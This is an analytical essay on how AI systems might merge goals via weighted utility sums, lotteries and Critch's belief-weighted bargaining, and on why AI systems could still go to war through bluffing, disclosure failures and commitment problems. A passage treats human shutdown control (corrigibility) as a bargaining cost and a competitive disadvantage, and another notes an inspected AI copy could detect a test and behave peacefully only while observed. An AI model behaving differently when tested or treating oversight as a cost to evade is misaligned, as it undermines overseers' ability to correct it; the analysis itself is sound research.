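*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI serving many people can likewise make a choice that is bad for all of them unless it adds up their utility functions on some agreed scale. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Mongin notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. A merger doesn't depend on that argument, because the weights can reflect the bargain the parties reached rather than how much each party's welfare matters.

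### Why weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do not give a 60–40 split

It is tempting to read a weight as a share. Take a single station with 100 units, and let both systems value every unit equally. If A gets x units, then with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the successor maximizes

W = 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x

This rises with every unit that goes to A, so the successor gives A all 100. B would do better to fight if it had any reasonable chance of winning. With equal weights, W is 50 however the electricity is divided, so the successor has no reason to prefer an even split. The slightest change in the weights would then make it give everything to one side.

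With two stations there is a wide range of weights that both sides can live with, but the result still moves in jumps:

| Weight on A's utility | Station X goes to | Station Y goes to | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | B | B | 0 | 120 |
| Between 1/6 and 5/6 | A | B | 100 | 100 |
| Above 5/6 | A | A | 120 | 0 |

Raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing here. If A is the stronger side and insists on slightly more than 100, no weight by itself will produce that outcome.

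The parties can hold a lottery before they build the successor. With one station, the lottery could give a 0.6 chance of a successor that serves only A and a 0.4 chance of one that serves only B. The expected shares of A and B are then 60 and 40, and whichever successor they build is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

Dai's second post from 2008 describes a case where only a lottery helps. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same goal for staples. Splitting the universe in half would satisfy neither. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the odds were 51% to 49%, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a fair coin toss, but the successor would have no reason to toss the coin, since an expected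 utility maximizer never rates a gamble above the better of its two outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if their successor was irrational by the standard theory. If they toss the coin before merging, the successor can be rational in the standard sense.

A lottery can also waste value. With two stations, a 0.6 chance of getting both is worth 72 to A and a 0.4 chance is worth 48 to B, but splitting the stations would give each party 100. To favour A slightly, they should combine a 0.8 chance of one station each with a 0.2 chance that A gets both. A then expects 104 and B expects 80. This wastes nothing, because both outcomes maximize the same weighted sum of the parties' values, with a weight of 5/6 on A's and 1/6 on B's. Whatever the odds, the loser would gain by backing out, so the parties have to give up control of their resources before the draw.

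**Fixed shares.** A and B could require the successor to spend 60% of each resource on A's goal. With one station, this gives exactly 60 to A and 40 to B. With two, it gives A 60 × 1 + 60 × 0.2 = 72 and B 48, the same as the wasteful lottery. The successor could let the two shares trade with each other, but then the parties would have to set prices again.

**Diminishing returns.** If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the successor stops giving electricity to A once a further unit would add more to W by going to B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the split then depends on how quickly returns diminish:

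| Utility of a share of x units | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0 |
| √x | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| ln x | 60 | 40 |

Each party's share matches its weight when both utilities are logarithmic. Parties with other utility functions could still get a 60–40 split by choosing different weights, such as about 0.55 and 0.45 if both utilities are square roots.

Parties with constant returns could imitate this by agreeing to distort their utility functions slightly. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests doing so to let the successor aim for a particular compromise. For example, A and B could tell it to value a share at x − 0.001x², which makes the whole station worth 90 instead of 100. A weight of about 0.511 on A's utility would then give A 60 units.

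All-or-nothing allocation can be a good bargain for both sides. Suppose A and B both have constant returns to electricity. One will get 1.1 units of value from each unit of electricity and the other will get 1, and each is equally likely to be the more productive one. An even split of 100 units is worth 52.5 to each on average. A successor that gives all 100 units to the more productive side is worth 0.5 × 110 = 55 to each on average. Both would agree to this in advance, but the less productive one would want to withdraw as soon as it found out which it was.

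### The choice of a common scale

Weights have no meaning until the parties fix the scales of their utility functions, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. A's values for electricity from X and Y could just as well be 10 and 2 as 1 and 0.2. A successor that weighted the new numbers equally with B's would assign A both stations, because Y would now add 2 by going to A and only 1 by going to B.

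The obvious rule, setting each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, removes the effect of multiplying by ten but favors the party that is easier to satisfy. Suppose A can use all 100 units of a single station, while B can use only 60. Each unit up to 60 is worth 1/60 to B on the new scale and 1/100 to A, so with equal weights the successor gives B 60 units and A the remaining 40. B also has a reason to claim that it needs only 60 when it could use more.

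AI systems that merge their goals can agree on an outcome and then work out weights that produce it, along with a lottery if necessary. The scale they use therefore doesn't have to be a true comparison of their satisfaction, and choosing it becomes part of the dispute over shares.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's sum works when the parties agree on the probabilities. Dai found in 2008 that averaging their beliefs can fail when they don't. For example, two AIs find a locked safe and can try a combination for $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each has a different guess that it thinks is 90% likely to be right, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a try, more than the dollar is worth. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. Trying either would then be worth 1.35, less than the dollar, so the successor would try neither. Knowing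 this, both AIs would refuse to merge.

Critch worked out what a jointly owned machine should do instead. He considers two parties, such as rival countries, that might build one powerful AI system together rather than race to build their own. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about what the machine will observe, and they still disagree after learning each other's views. Robert Aumann's theorem that agents cannot agree to disagree applies only to agents that started from the same beliefs, so it doesn't rule this out.

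Critch proved that the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both parties, exactly when there are starting weights for which the machine always chooses the action that maximizes

wA × PA(observations) × EA[UA] + wB × PB(observations) × EB[UB]

PA(observations) is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to the machine's observations, given its past actions. EA[UA] is the utility that A would now expect from the action. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. In the safe example, it could spend A's dollar on A's guess and B's dollar on B's guess, as the separate AIs would have done.

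The formula also moves weight towards whichever party predicts better. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. If the event happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2:1. If it doesn't, the ratio becomes 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 1:3.

Both sides can want this arrangement because it works like a bet. A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of getting two-thirds of the weight and a 0.2 chance of getting a quarter, for an average of 0.583. B's average by its own beliefs is also 0.583, so each expects more than its original half.

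Critch used the example of a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob to show what parties lose by refusing such bets. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't do this, so it gives each of them half, worth 20, unless the weights are so lopsided that one person risks getting nothing. When the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities in Critch's formula always match, so the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

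These shifts compound, so ten independent events like the one A predicted better would turn equal weights into 1,024 to 1 in A's favor. B agreed to this only because it thought such a run very unlikely, and by then it would have almost nothing to gain from keeping the deal. Critch also pointed out that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a machine that serves only A satisfies it. The weights must also leave both sides better off than they would be without a deal, and the parties may lie about their beliefs to get better terms. If B disagrees because it has seen evidence that A hasn't, A should try to learn from B before betting against it, perhaps by trading some weight for the information.

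Dai replied in 2019 that AI systems might use a decision procedure that is "closed under" merging, meaning that two systems using it could merge into a third that also uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory already had this property, leaving aside uncertainty about the results of calculations, though he said he had not spent much time on the question. An agent that follows this theory chooses a complete plan based on its starting beliefs and continues to judge the plan by those beliefs as evidence arrives. Critch's mathematics gives the idea some support. Viewed from the start, his machine maximizes one fixed weighted sum over complete plans, and the weights change only when its choices are described step by step. Dai's reply therefore removes an apparent inconsistency in the merged system's goals, but the bet remains because the system would still favour the better predictor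 in practice.

### Can real AI systems merge?

Weighted sums require utility functions, but current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can simply read a utility function off a neural network. Dai replied that each system could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, without writing its goals down as a formula, and the successor could maximize a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. To choose the weights, though, the systems would probably have to understand what was inside those parts.

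The evaluating part might be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. In that case, Dai expected systems with cleanly separable goals to be nearly as intelligent as the others and to outcompete them because they could merge. This assumes that making goals separable reduces ability only slightly and that merging brings a large advantage, and neither has been shown. Evidence also suggests that the choices of current language models fit no utility function, and such systems would have nothing suitable to isolate.

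Systems without utility functions could still negotiate a compromise and jointly train a successor to pursue it. They would lose Harsanyi's guarantee that the successor never chooses one option when both of them prefer another. This approach would favour systems with simple goals, such as making paperclips, because those are easier to specify and pass on.

Some ways of combining agents don't start from utilities over resources. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo represent each agent inside a network as a probability distribution over outcomes. They prove that a weighted average of these distributions cannot make every member strictly better off, but that averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result can, if there are at least three possible outcomes. This is consistent with Harsanyi because a member's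 welfare here depends on the probabilities that the combined agent assigns, not on a share of resources. The best way to combine two agents therefore depends on what one takes their goals to be.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, disputes the idea that AI systems will suddenly become one agent. Current systems cannot merge, and he expects the ability to coordinate to grow gradually and to differ between systems. Humans would then see power concentrating and could respond before it went too far. He also expects that if humans hand over control to AI systems, they will do it when those systems coordinate only modestly better than people, so humans would not face the problem of flawless mergers while still in charge.

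Even if progress is gradual, advanced systems could still end up acting as one agent. Dai argued that we should expect this because developers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, some of those minds will be much better at coordination, and competition will favour them. One objection is that evolution also rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to make it mutual. His position is largely compatible with Barnett's, since Barnett's argument is about when merging becomes easy and Dai's is about whether it eventually will.

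Human control may be another obstacle to merging. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that humans can shut them down or change them. Dai argued that if this control must extend to a system's successors, the system seemingly cannot merge with one that isn't corrigible or is controlled by different people. The other party would hand its resources to a successor that someone else could switch off. He saw this as a competitive disadvantage for corrigible systems.

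The difficulty makes a merger less attractive but doesn't always rule it out. Suppose A's developers could shut down the successor in the two-station example, and B thought there was a 30% chance that they would do so before B got anything. The merger would be worth 70 to B, still more than the 60 it gets from an even split. B would prefer the split only if it put the chance of a shutdown above 40%. If both systems' developers agreed to share control over shutting down the successor, B's developers could block a shutdown that harmed B's interests. Trade avoids the problem because A and B remain separate, each under its own developers' control. With a 30% risk of shutdown, B would choose trade over merger unless trading used up more than 30 units of B's gain.

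## War from private information

Two parties can have a wide bargaining range and still fight because one of them doesn't know where it lies. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. War with a weak B is worth 70 to A and 10 to B, so a weak B would let A have up to 90 units to avoid it. War with a strong B is worth 30 to A and 50 to B, so a strong B would let A have no more than 50.

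### Why a risky demand can be rational

A makes one demand, which B either accepts or answers with war.

| A's demand | A gets if B is weak | A gets if B is strong | A's average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 30 (war) | 60 |

If q is the chance that B is strong, demanding 90 brings A an average of

90(1 − q) + 30q = 90 − 60q

Demanding 90 beats the safe demand of 50 whenever q, the probability that B is strong, is below two-thirds. No other demand beats both. A demand between 50 and 90 still leads to war with a strong B and gets less from a weak one, and a demand above 90 leads to war with either. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A demands 90, and half the time the result is a war in which the two sides together lose 20 units. If B turns out to be strong, A would have done better to demand 50, but 90 was still its best choice given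 what it knew.

The cheaper the war, the more willing A is to gamble. If d is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chance of winning, and the costs of war are shares of the prize, A prefers the risky demand when

q < d / (d + cA + cB)

Here d is 0.4 and the costs add up to 0.2, so A gambles when q, the probability that B is strong, is below two-thirds. If war cost each side only 1 unit, A would gamble even if it were 95% sure that B was strong. If war cost each side 20 units, A would gamble only if q were below one-half.

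A and B can also go to war when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Fearon showed that uncertainty about the other side's costs is enough. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 units or 30. B would concede up to 70 units if its cost is 10 and up to 90 if its cost is 30. War is worth 50 units to A, so A does better by demanding 90 than 70 if it thinks the chance of the lower cost is less than a half. If B's cost is 10, it rejects the demand and they fight.

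### Honest disagreement and bluffing

Suppose B is strong, but A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, the average of 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. B knows it is strong, so it also puts its own chance at 0.6. The estimates add up to 1.2 even though neither side is lying or reasoning badly, and pooling their evidence would end the disagreement. Fearon therefore argued that a lack of information can't explain a war by itself, and that one also has to explain why the parties don't share what they know.

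The two systems may not share their private information because B has a reason to lie about its strength. A weak B gets 10 units if A demands 90, and 50 if it convinces A that it is strong. A weak B will therefore claim to be strong, as a strong B would, and A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proved that if making an announcement does not itself lower B's payoff, A's demand and the risk of war are the same whatever B announces, leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

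A claim becomes more believable when making it requires a sacrifice that deters the weak more than the strong. Burning resources would not work here. A strong B can get 50 units by fighting, so it gains nothing if A lowers its demand to 50 and only 5 units if A lowers it to 45. A weak B would gain at least 40 units from either reduction, so it would burn as much as a strong B would. States instead use signals such as mobilizing troops, which a determined state fears less because it is readier to fight. Fearon pointed out that these signals work by creating a real risk of war, so they can make war more likely overall.

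Strong parties sometimes have a reason to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this, but explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

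Reliable proof would stop a weak B from bluffing, but it would not help a party in Japan's position, because proving its advantage would give that advantage away.

### What AI systems could show each other

A state can let inspectors count its missiles, but it can't let them read its leaders' intentions. AI systems might be able to give each other something close to that access. Clifton suggests that each system could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart understood its commitments. One system could also run a copy of the other through simulated attacks to see when it would fight.

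A less intrusive method is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which an AI company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's parameters. The company keeps the parameters secret but provides a proof with each answer that the model with that fingerprint produced it.

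These proofs are still slow for large computations. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives a time of about 120 seconds for proving one full pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The paper's own method takes under a second because it proves only that a recorded output matches the output of a second run, which someone trustworthy still has to do.

Secure hardware offers a third possibility, which researchers have developed for selling inventions. An inventor has to show an idea to a buyer to get paid, but a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), each side sends an AI agent into a sealed computing environment where the agents can examine the invention freely. If the environment is fully secure, neither side learns more about the other's secrets than the final result reveals. *Security awareness in LLM agents*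 (2026) describes how, once the agents agree, the environment releases the invention and the commitment to pay in a single transaction. Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so the scheme spreads the secret over several providers to prevent any single breach from exposing it.

### Unravelling

If B can prove its strength, A may be able to infer how strong B is even when B says nothing. Suppose giving proof uses none of B's resources, and A would settle for 45 units if B proved it was strong. A strong B would then show its proof, because it would get 55 units instead of the 50 it expects from war. A weak B has no proof to show, so A infers from its silence that it is weak and demands 90 units, which B accepts. Economists call this *unravelling*.

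The name makes more sense with more than two types. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%, all equally likely, and A assumes that a silent B has the average strength of the types that stay silent. That average starts at 40%, so a B at 50% or 60% gains by proving its strength. The average among the rest is then 30%, so a B at 40% gains by disclosing too. That lowers the average to 25%, and a B at 30% discloses. Only a B at 20% stays silent, so A can infer B's strength from its silence.

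Unravelling removes the risk of war in these examples, but it may leave B worse off than if it could prove nothing. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is strong, it makes the safe demand and B gets 50 units whichever type it is. With free proof, a strong B gets 55 and a weak B gets 10, an average of 43.75, so before learning its type B would rather commit to revealing nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar case in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. The AI would always disclose strength, so its silence reveals that the defender is weak and exposes it to a major attack. An AI that could commit in advance to staying silent would avoid this. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that an AI known to be incapable of lying often has the same problem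 without any proof technology, because others can ask it directly and draw conclusions if it declines to answer.

Unravelling can fail if A isn't sure that B is able to prove its strength. Suppose the chance that B is strong is still 75%, but only half of strong Bs can prove it. Those that can prove it do so. The chance that a silent B is strong then falls from 75% to 60%, which is below two-thirds, so A demands 90 from any B that stays silent. Strong Bs without proof fight, which raises the risk of war from zero, when nobody could prove anything, to 37.5%. Clifton warns that although perfect disclosure might eliminate wars caused by private information, small improvements in the ability to disclose could make them worse, and this is one way that could happen.

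The cost of proof can also stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models managers who can pay to reveal what their firm is worth. Full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when every manager does at least as well by paying to disclose as by staying silent and letting investors assume the worst. A cost therefore stops unravelling only if it exceeds the benefit of disclosure for at least one manager. A strong B benefits little from proving its strength, because it can still fight and get 50 if A thinks it is weak, so it will give up at most 5 units to prove it.

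Proving strength may also expose something the other side can exploit. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival can't assess its army without also learning where the weak point is. Suppose B has such a weak point. If A attacked it, A would gain 8 units and B would lose 15, but if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 12. A won't guess, because guessing would lose it 2 units on average. After an inspection, A would know where to strike, and a strong B that had agreed to a 45–55 split would be left with 40 of its 55 units. A strong B therefore does better to refuse inspection and fight for an expected 50, so A can no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak.

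DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that helps explain the difference. Full unravelling is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types that would each like to pass for the next. Weak Bs want to pass for strong ones but not the reverse, so strength alone creates no cycle. But a B with its weak point in one of the two places would like A to believe it is in the other, so these two types do form a cycle.

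### Disclosure on condition of a deal

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for B to reveal its secrets only if A is already committed to using them in an agreed way. B's offer would be to open itself to inspection if A has bound itself to take 45 units should B prove strong and 90 should it prove weak, and to leave the weak point alone in either case. With both types equally likely, the results are:

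| Arrangement | A (average) | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A demands 90 | 60 | 10 | 50 (war) |
| Conditional disclosure | 67.5 | 10 | 55 |

Compared with the risky demand A would otherwise make, A and a strong B both gain and a weak B loses nothing.

In the general model, each player has a *type*, which is everything it knows that the others don't. Before learning their types, the players agree on how likely each combination of types is. After learning its type, each player submits a *device* that can read the other players' devices. The device determines whom the player discloses its type to and what it then does. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold its type but can't fake a different one. The players can also condition their actions on a shared random signal, which lets them draw lots.

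The theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan would produce it if everyone's type were known. It must also give every type of every player at least what that player could get while the others were punishing it:

xj(tj) ≥ max over aj of E[uj(t, aj, τ)]

Here xj(tj) is player j's payoff when its type is tj, aj is any action it might take in response, and τ is the punishment the other players have chosen. The average is over the other players' types, because they disclose nothing to a player they are punishing. The same punishment must work against every type of j, since the others may not know which type they face. Any efficient outcome that gives each type this minimum can therefore be an equilibrium.

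The proof constructs devices that do this. Each device checks whether all the others are the agreed devices. If they are, it discloses its player's type and carries out the plan. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices share their players' types with each other, withhold them from that player and punish it. That player gets at most the right-hand side of the inequality, so it can't gain by deviating. In the example, A and B punish each other by fighting. A weak B that rejected the arrangement would get 10 units from the war, the same as it gets from the deal.

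Commitment without verifiable disclosure would not be enough. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments and report their types but not prove them, so an outcome had to be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type could gain by claiming to be another. The arrangement in the table fails this test because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 55. Verifiable disclosure removes this requirement, which can otherwise rule out efficiency. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had shown that when a buyer and a seller each keep secret what a good is worth to them, there may be no way to guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain.

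The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the players will choose one or agree on which. A 48–52 split with a strong B would satisfy the theorem as well as 45–55 would. The theorem also requires that the players can read each other's devices and trust that they are binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions can do this to the necessary degree. They describe their result as an idealized standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

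Devices that recognize only exact copies of the agreed ones would also punish a cooperative stranger whose code was slightly different. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that judges other programs by what they would do rather than how they are written. With some small probability ε, it cooperates without checking, which prevents an endless loop of programs checking each other. A cheat can exploit this slightly, gaining at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest possible payoff. That is about 2 units when u is 100 and ε is 1%.

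### The limits of inspection

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that once a system shares its source code, its counterpart may be able to read its secrets there without disclosing anything in return. One remedy is to build systems in modules, so that a system can show the code for its strategy and hide the rest. Another is to put copies of both systems in a secure box, where they read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

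Even limited evidence can reveal more than its owner intended. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) discusses trading agents that publish records such as response times and refusal rates to prove that they behave as promised. Competitors could use these records to work out an agent's strategy. A steady pattern of delays, for example, might reveal how complex the agent's model is.

A system that has learned a secret can't easily be made to forget it. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), the underlying problem is that a system can't credibly promise not to exploit information after receiving it. The sealed environment for inventions partly solves this, because it can release the payment and the secret together. A's promise not to exploit B's weak point is harder to secure, because A has to keep the promise for as long as the weak point exists.

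B could hand over code that is unrelated to how it will behave. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the same model produced every answer, but not that this model controls B's weapons or that B has no other copies. An inspected copy might also recognize the test and act peacefully until the test ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program guards against this by hiding from each program how deep in a chain of simulations it is running, but a real system might find other clues that it is being tested. Greater intelligence doesn't clearly favour the inspector, because it also helps the party faking its code.

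Even when an AI has its rival's genuine code, it may need simulations that use a lot of resources to find out how willing the rival is to fight, as in Clifton's example of future AI civilizations. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A gets 60 on average from the risky demand. If A knew B's type, it could demand 90 from a weak B or 50 from a strong one and average 70. A would therefore spend at most 10 units on a simulation that settled the question. The average loss from the wars it would prevent is also 10 units, so a simulation that used more than that would waste more than it saved.

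AI systems may also have too little time to share information. Clifton points out that systems that can't yet inspect each other might first have to design more transparent successors, and that a system could fall behind its rivals by spending effort on this. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent. Hammond and colleagues add that some information may be too complex to convey before a quick decision is due, though they expect incentives to keep secrets to become the greater obstacle as systems grow more capable.

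Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether more information leads to better outcomes. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. But these programs had no hidden strength to bluff about. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) gave language models more information about each other in trade and bargaining. Full disclosure raised GPT-6 Luna's gains from trade but lowered GPT-6 Sol's. In bargaining, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 made more balanced offers under full disclosure but reached substantially less balanced outcomes.

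## War because promises cannot be trusted

Two systems that know everything about each other can still fight if neither can trust the other's promises. Wei Dai gave an example in the 2019 exchange about whether AI systems would coordinate better than humans. His critic had suggested that wars happen only when the parties lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they would agree to skip the fighting.

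Suppose A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and let A take over on nine of the ten results. Each side would have the same odds as in a war, without the damage. But if A loses the roll, it is still the stronger side and can attack anyway. B then survives only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its chance of survival falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. B would do better to fight at once.

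B could also surrender in return for compensation worth at least as much as its one-in-ten chance of winning. Dai pointed out that after taking over B, A could take the compensation back. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that is better for both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

### Indivisible prizes

Fearon treated a prize that the parties cannot divide as a separate explanation for war. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that it is really a commitment problem. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, because one side ends up with the whole prize and neither knows in advance which. If A would win with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, these are the values of fighting and of drawing lots at the same odds:

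War: p(1 − d) for A and (1 − p)(1 − d) for B

Draw: p for A and 1 − p for B

The draw is better for both whenever war destroys anything. In the earlier example where fighting would wreck a fifth of the power station, war was worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. A draw at the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. So there is always a deal that both prefer to war, but they may have no way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compared this to a contract dispute between two companies. Both would rather go to arbitration than to court if their odds are the same and the fees are lower, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can still sue.

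The argument also applies to risk-seeking parties. In an earlier example, a risk-seeking A preferred war to any division that B would accept. A would prefer drawing lots to war, because it offers the same gamble without the losses. Powell therefore reduced Fearon's three explanations to two, private information and commitment problems. AI systems can easily draw lots, so the real obstacle is likely to be enforcing the result.

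### Preventive war

A party starts a *preventive war* because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose A and B will share the power station for two periods, and it delivers 100 units of electricity in each. If they fight in either period, each side loses 10 units, and the winner gets all the electricity from then on. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 0.3 in the second.

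War now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units to A and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to B. To keep the peace, B has to give A at least 150 over the two periods. B can give up all 100 units in the first period. In the second, war would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B, so B would fight rather than keep less than 60. A can therefore count on at most 40 units in the second period, or 140 in total, which is less than the 150 it expects from war now.

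| Outcome | Units for A | Units for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now (expected) | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| The most that B can credibly give A | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Split that needs enforcement | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both sides prefer the 160–40 split to war. Under it, A would get 100 units in the first period and 60 in the second, when B would get 40. But B could expect 60 by fighting in the second period. A foresees that B would break the agreement, so it attacks first, while it is still strong. Even if B sincerely intends to keep its promise when it makes it, A has to consider what B will want later.

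Whether A and B fight depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could credibly offer 160 units and they could avoid war. They could also avoid war if the shift stayed the same but war cost each side more than 15 units.

Neither side is hiding anything in this example, so the disclosure methods in the previous section would not help. Powell argued that private information also explains some real wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Fearon doubted that the fighters were still uncertain about each other's strength after so long. When Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain of his aims, which made it more willing to fight. In Powell's reading, Britain had learned that it would rather fight Hitler than satisfy him.

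### Powell's general condition

Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) had already found a common structure in models of wars, coups and other costly struggles. Two parties divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force to secure a share, but force destroys some of the benefits. The share each party can secure by force changes over time.

Let V be everything that remains to be divided, now and later. Let MA and MB be what A and B can each guarantee themselves now, by fighting if necessary, and let MB′ be what B will be able to guarantee itself from the next period on. Leaving aside any preference for getting benefits sooner, war is unavoidable when

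MB′ − MB > V − (MA + MB)

The left side is B's gain in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the preventive war example, B's guaranteed amount rises by 30, from 30 to 60, while peace saves only 200 − (150 + 30) = 20.

B will insist on at least MB′ later, so A can get at most V − MB′ from peace. If A can get more than that by fighting now, it fights. Parties that discount the future multiply MB′ by a number δ between 0 and 1, because B's later strength matters less to them today.

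For very patient parties and a resource that lasts indefinitely, there is a simpler version. If war destroys a fraction d of the resource for good, a single shift of size Δ in the odds leads to war when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of the resource, it becomes unavoidable when one side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth, the threshold is 25 points.

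The same logic applies to coups in a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The rich can seize power with little loss to themselves during a recession, and the poor would like to prevent a coup by keeping taxes low for years. But once the economy recovers and the threat passes, the poor would raise taxes again, so the rich stage the coup during the recession. Powell also showed that the condition never holds when the parties face the same situation in every period. If they are patient enough, such parties always have an efficient equilibrium.

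### Striking first

In a *pre-emptive war*, a party attacks because whoever strikes first has an advantage. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but either would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first. Suppose also that war destroys a tenth of the 100 units. The attacker expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 units, so each side demands at least 54 to refrain from attacking. These demands total 108, so no division can satisfy both. If war destroyed a fifth, each would demand only 48, and an even split would satisfy both.

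Powell's condition covers this case because A gives B power by choosing to negotiate. If A attacks, B expects 0.4 × 90 = 36 units. If A negotiates, B can strike first and expect 54. This gain of 18 units is larger than the 10 units that peace saves. AI systems would face this kind of problem if a cyberattack could disable a rival's defences before the rival responded. The larger the advantage of surprise, the more destructive war has to be for both systems to prefer negotiating.

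Cyber weapons might also reduce the incentive to strike first, if each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems. Fearon suggests that a state with this suspicion will be less sure that any complicated operation will work.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Sometimes the parties are bargaining over something that makes whoever holds it stronger. If B gets more electricity, for example, it can run the computers that design its weapons. A might be willing to give up a little if it could trust B not to use its new strength to demand more. States have faced this problem with strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

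Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that a side in A's position doesn't generally fight to avoid making the first concession. In his model, one state proposes a new division of territory in each period, and the other accepts or fights. The territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. If the odds change smoothly with territory, the state making demands can always ask for a slice small enough that the other would rather yield than fight. War then never happens in equilibrium, although one state may lose territory slice by slice.

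If holding more territory only slightly improves a state's odds of winning a war, the states usually settle at a stable division. If it improves them a lot, the state that starts out weaker can lose nearly everything without a war.

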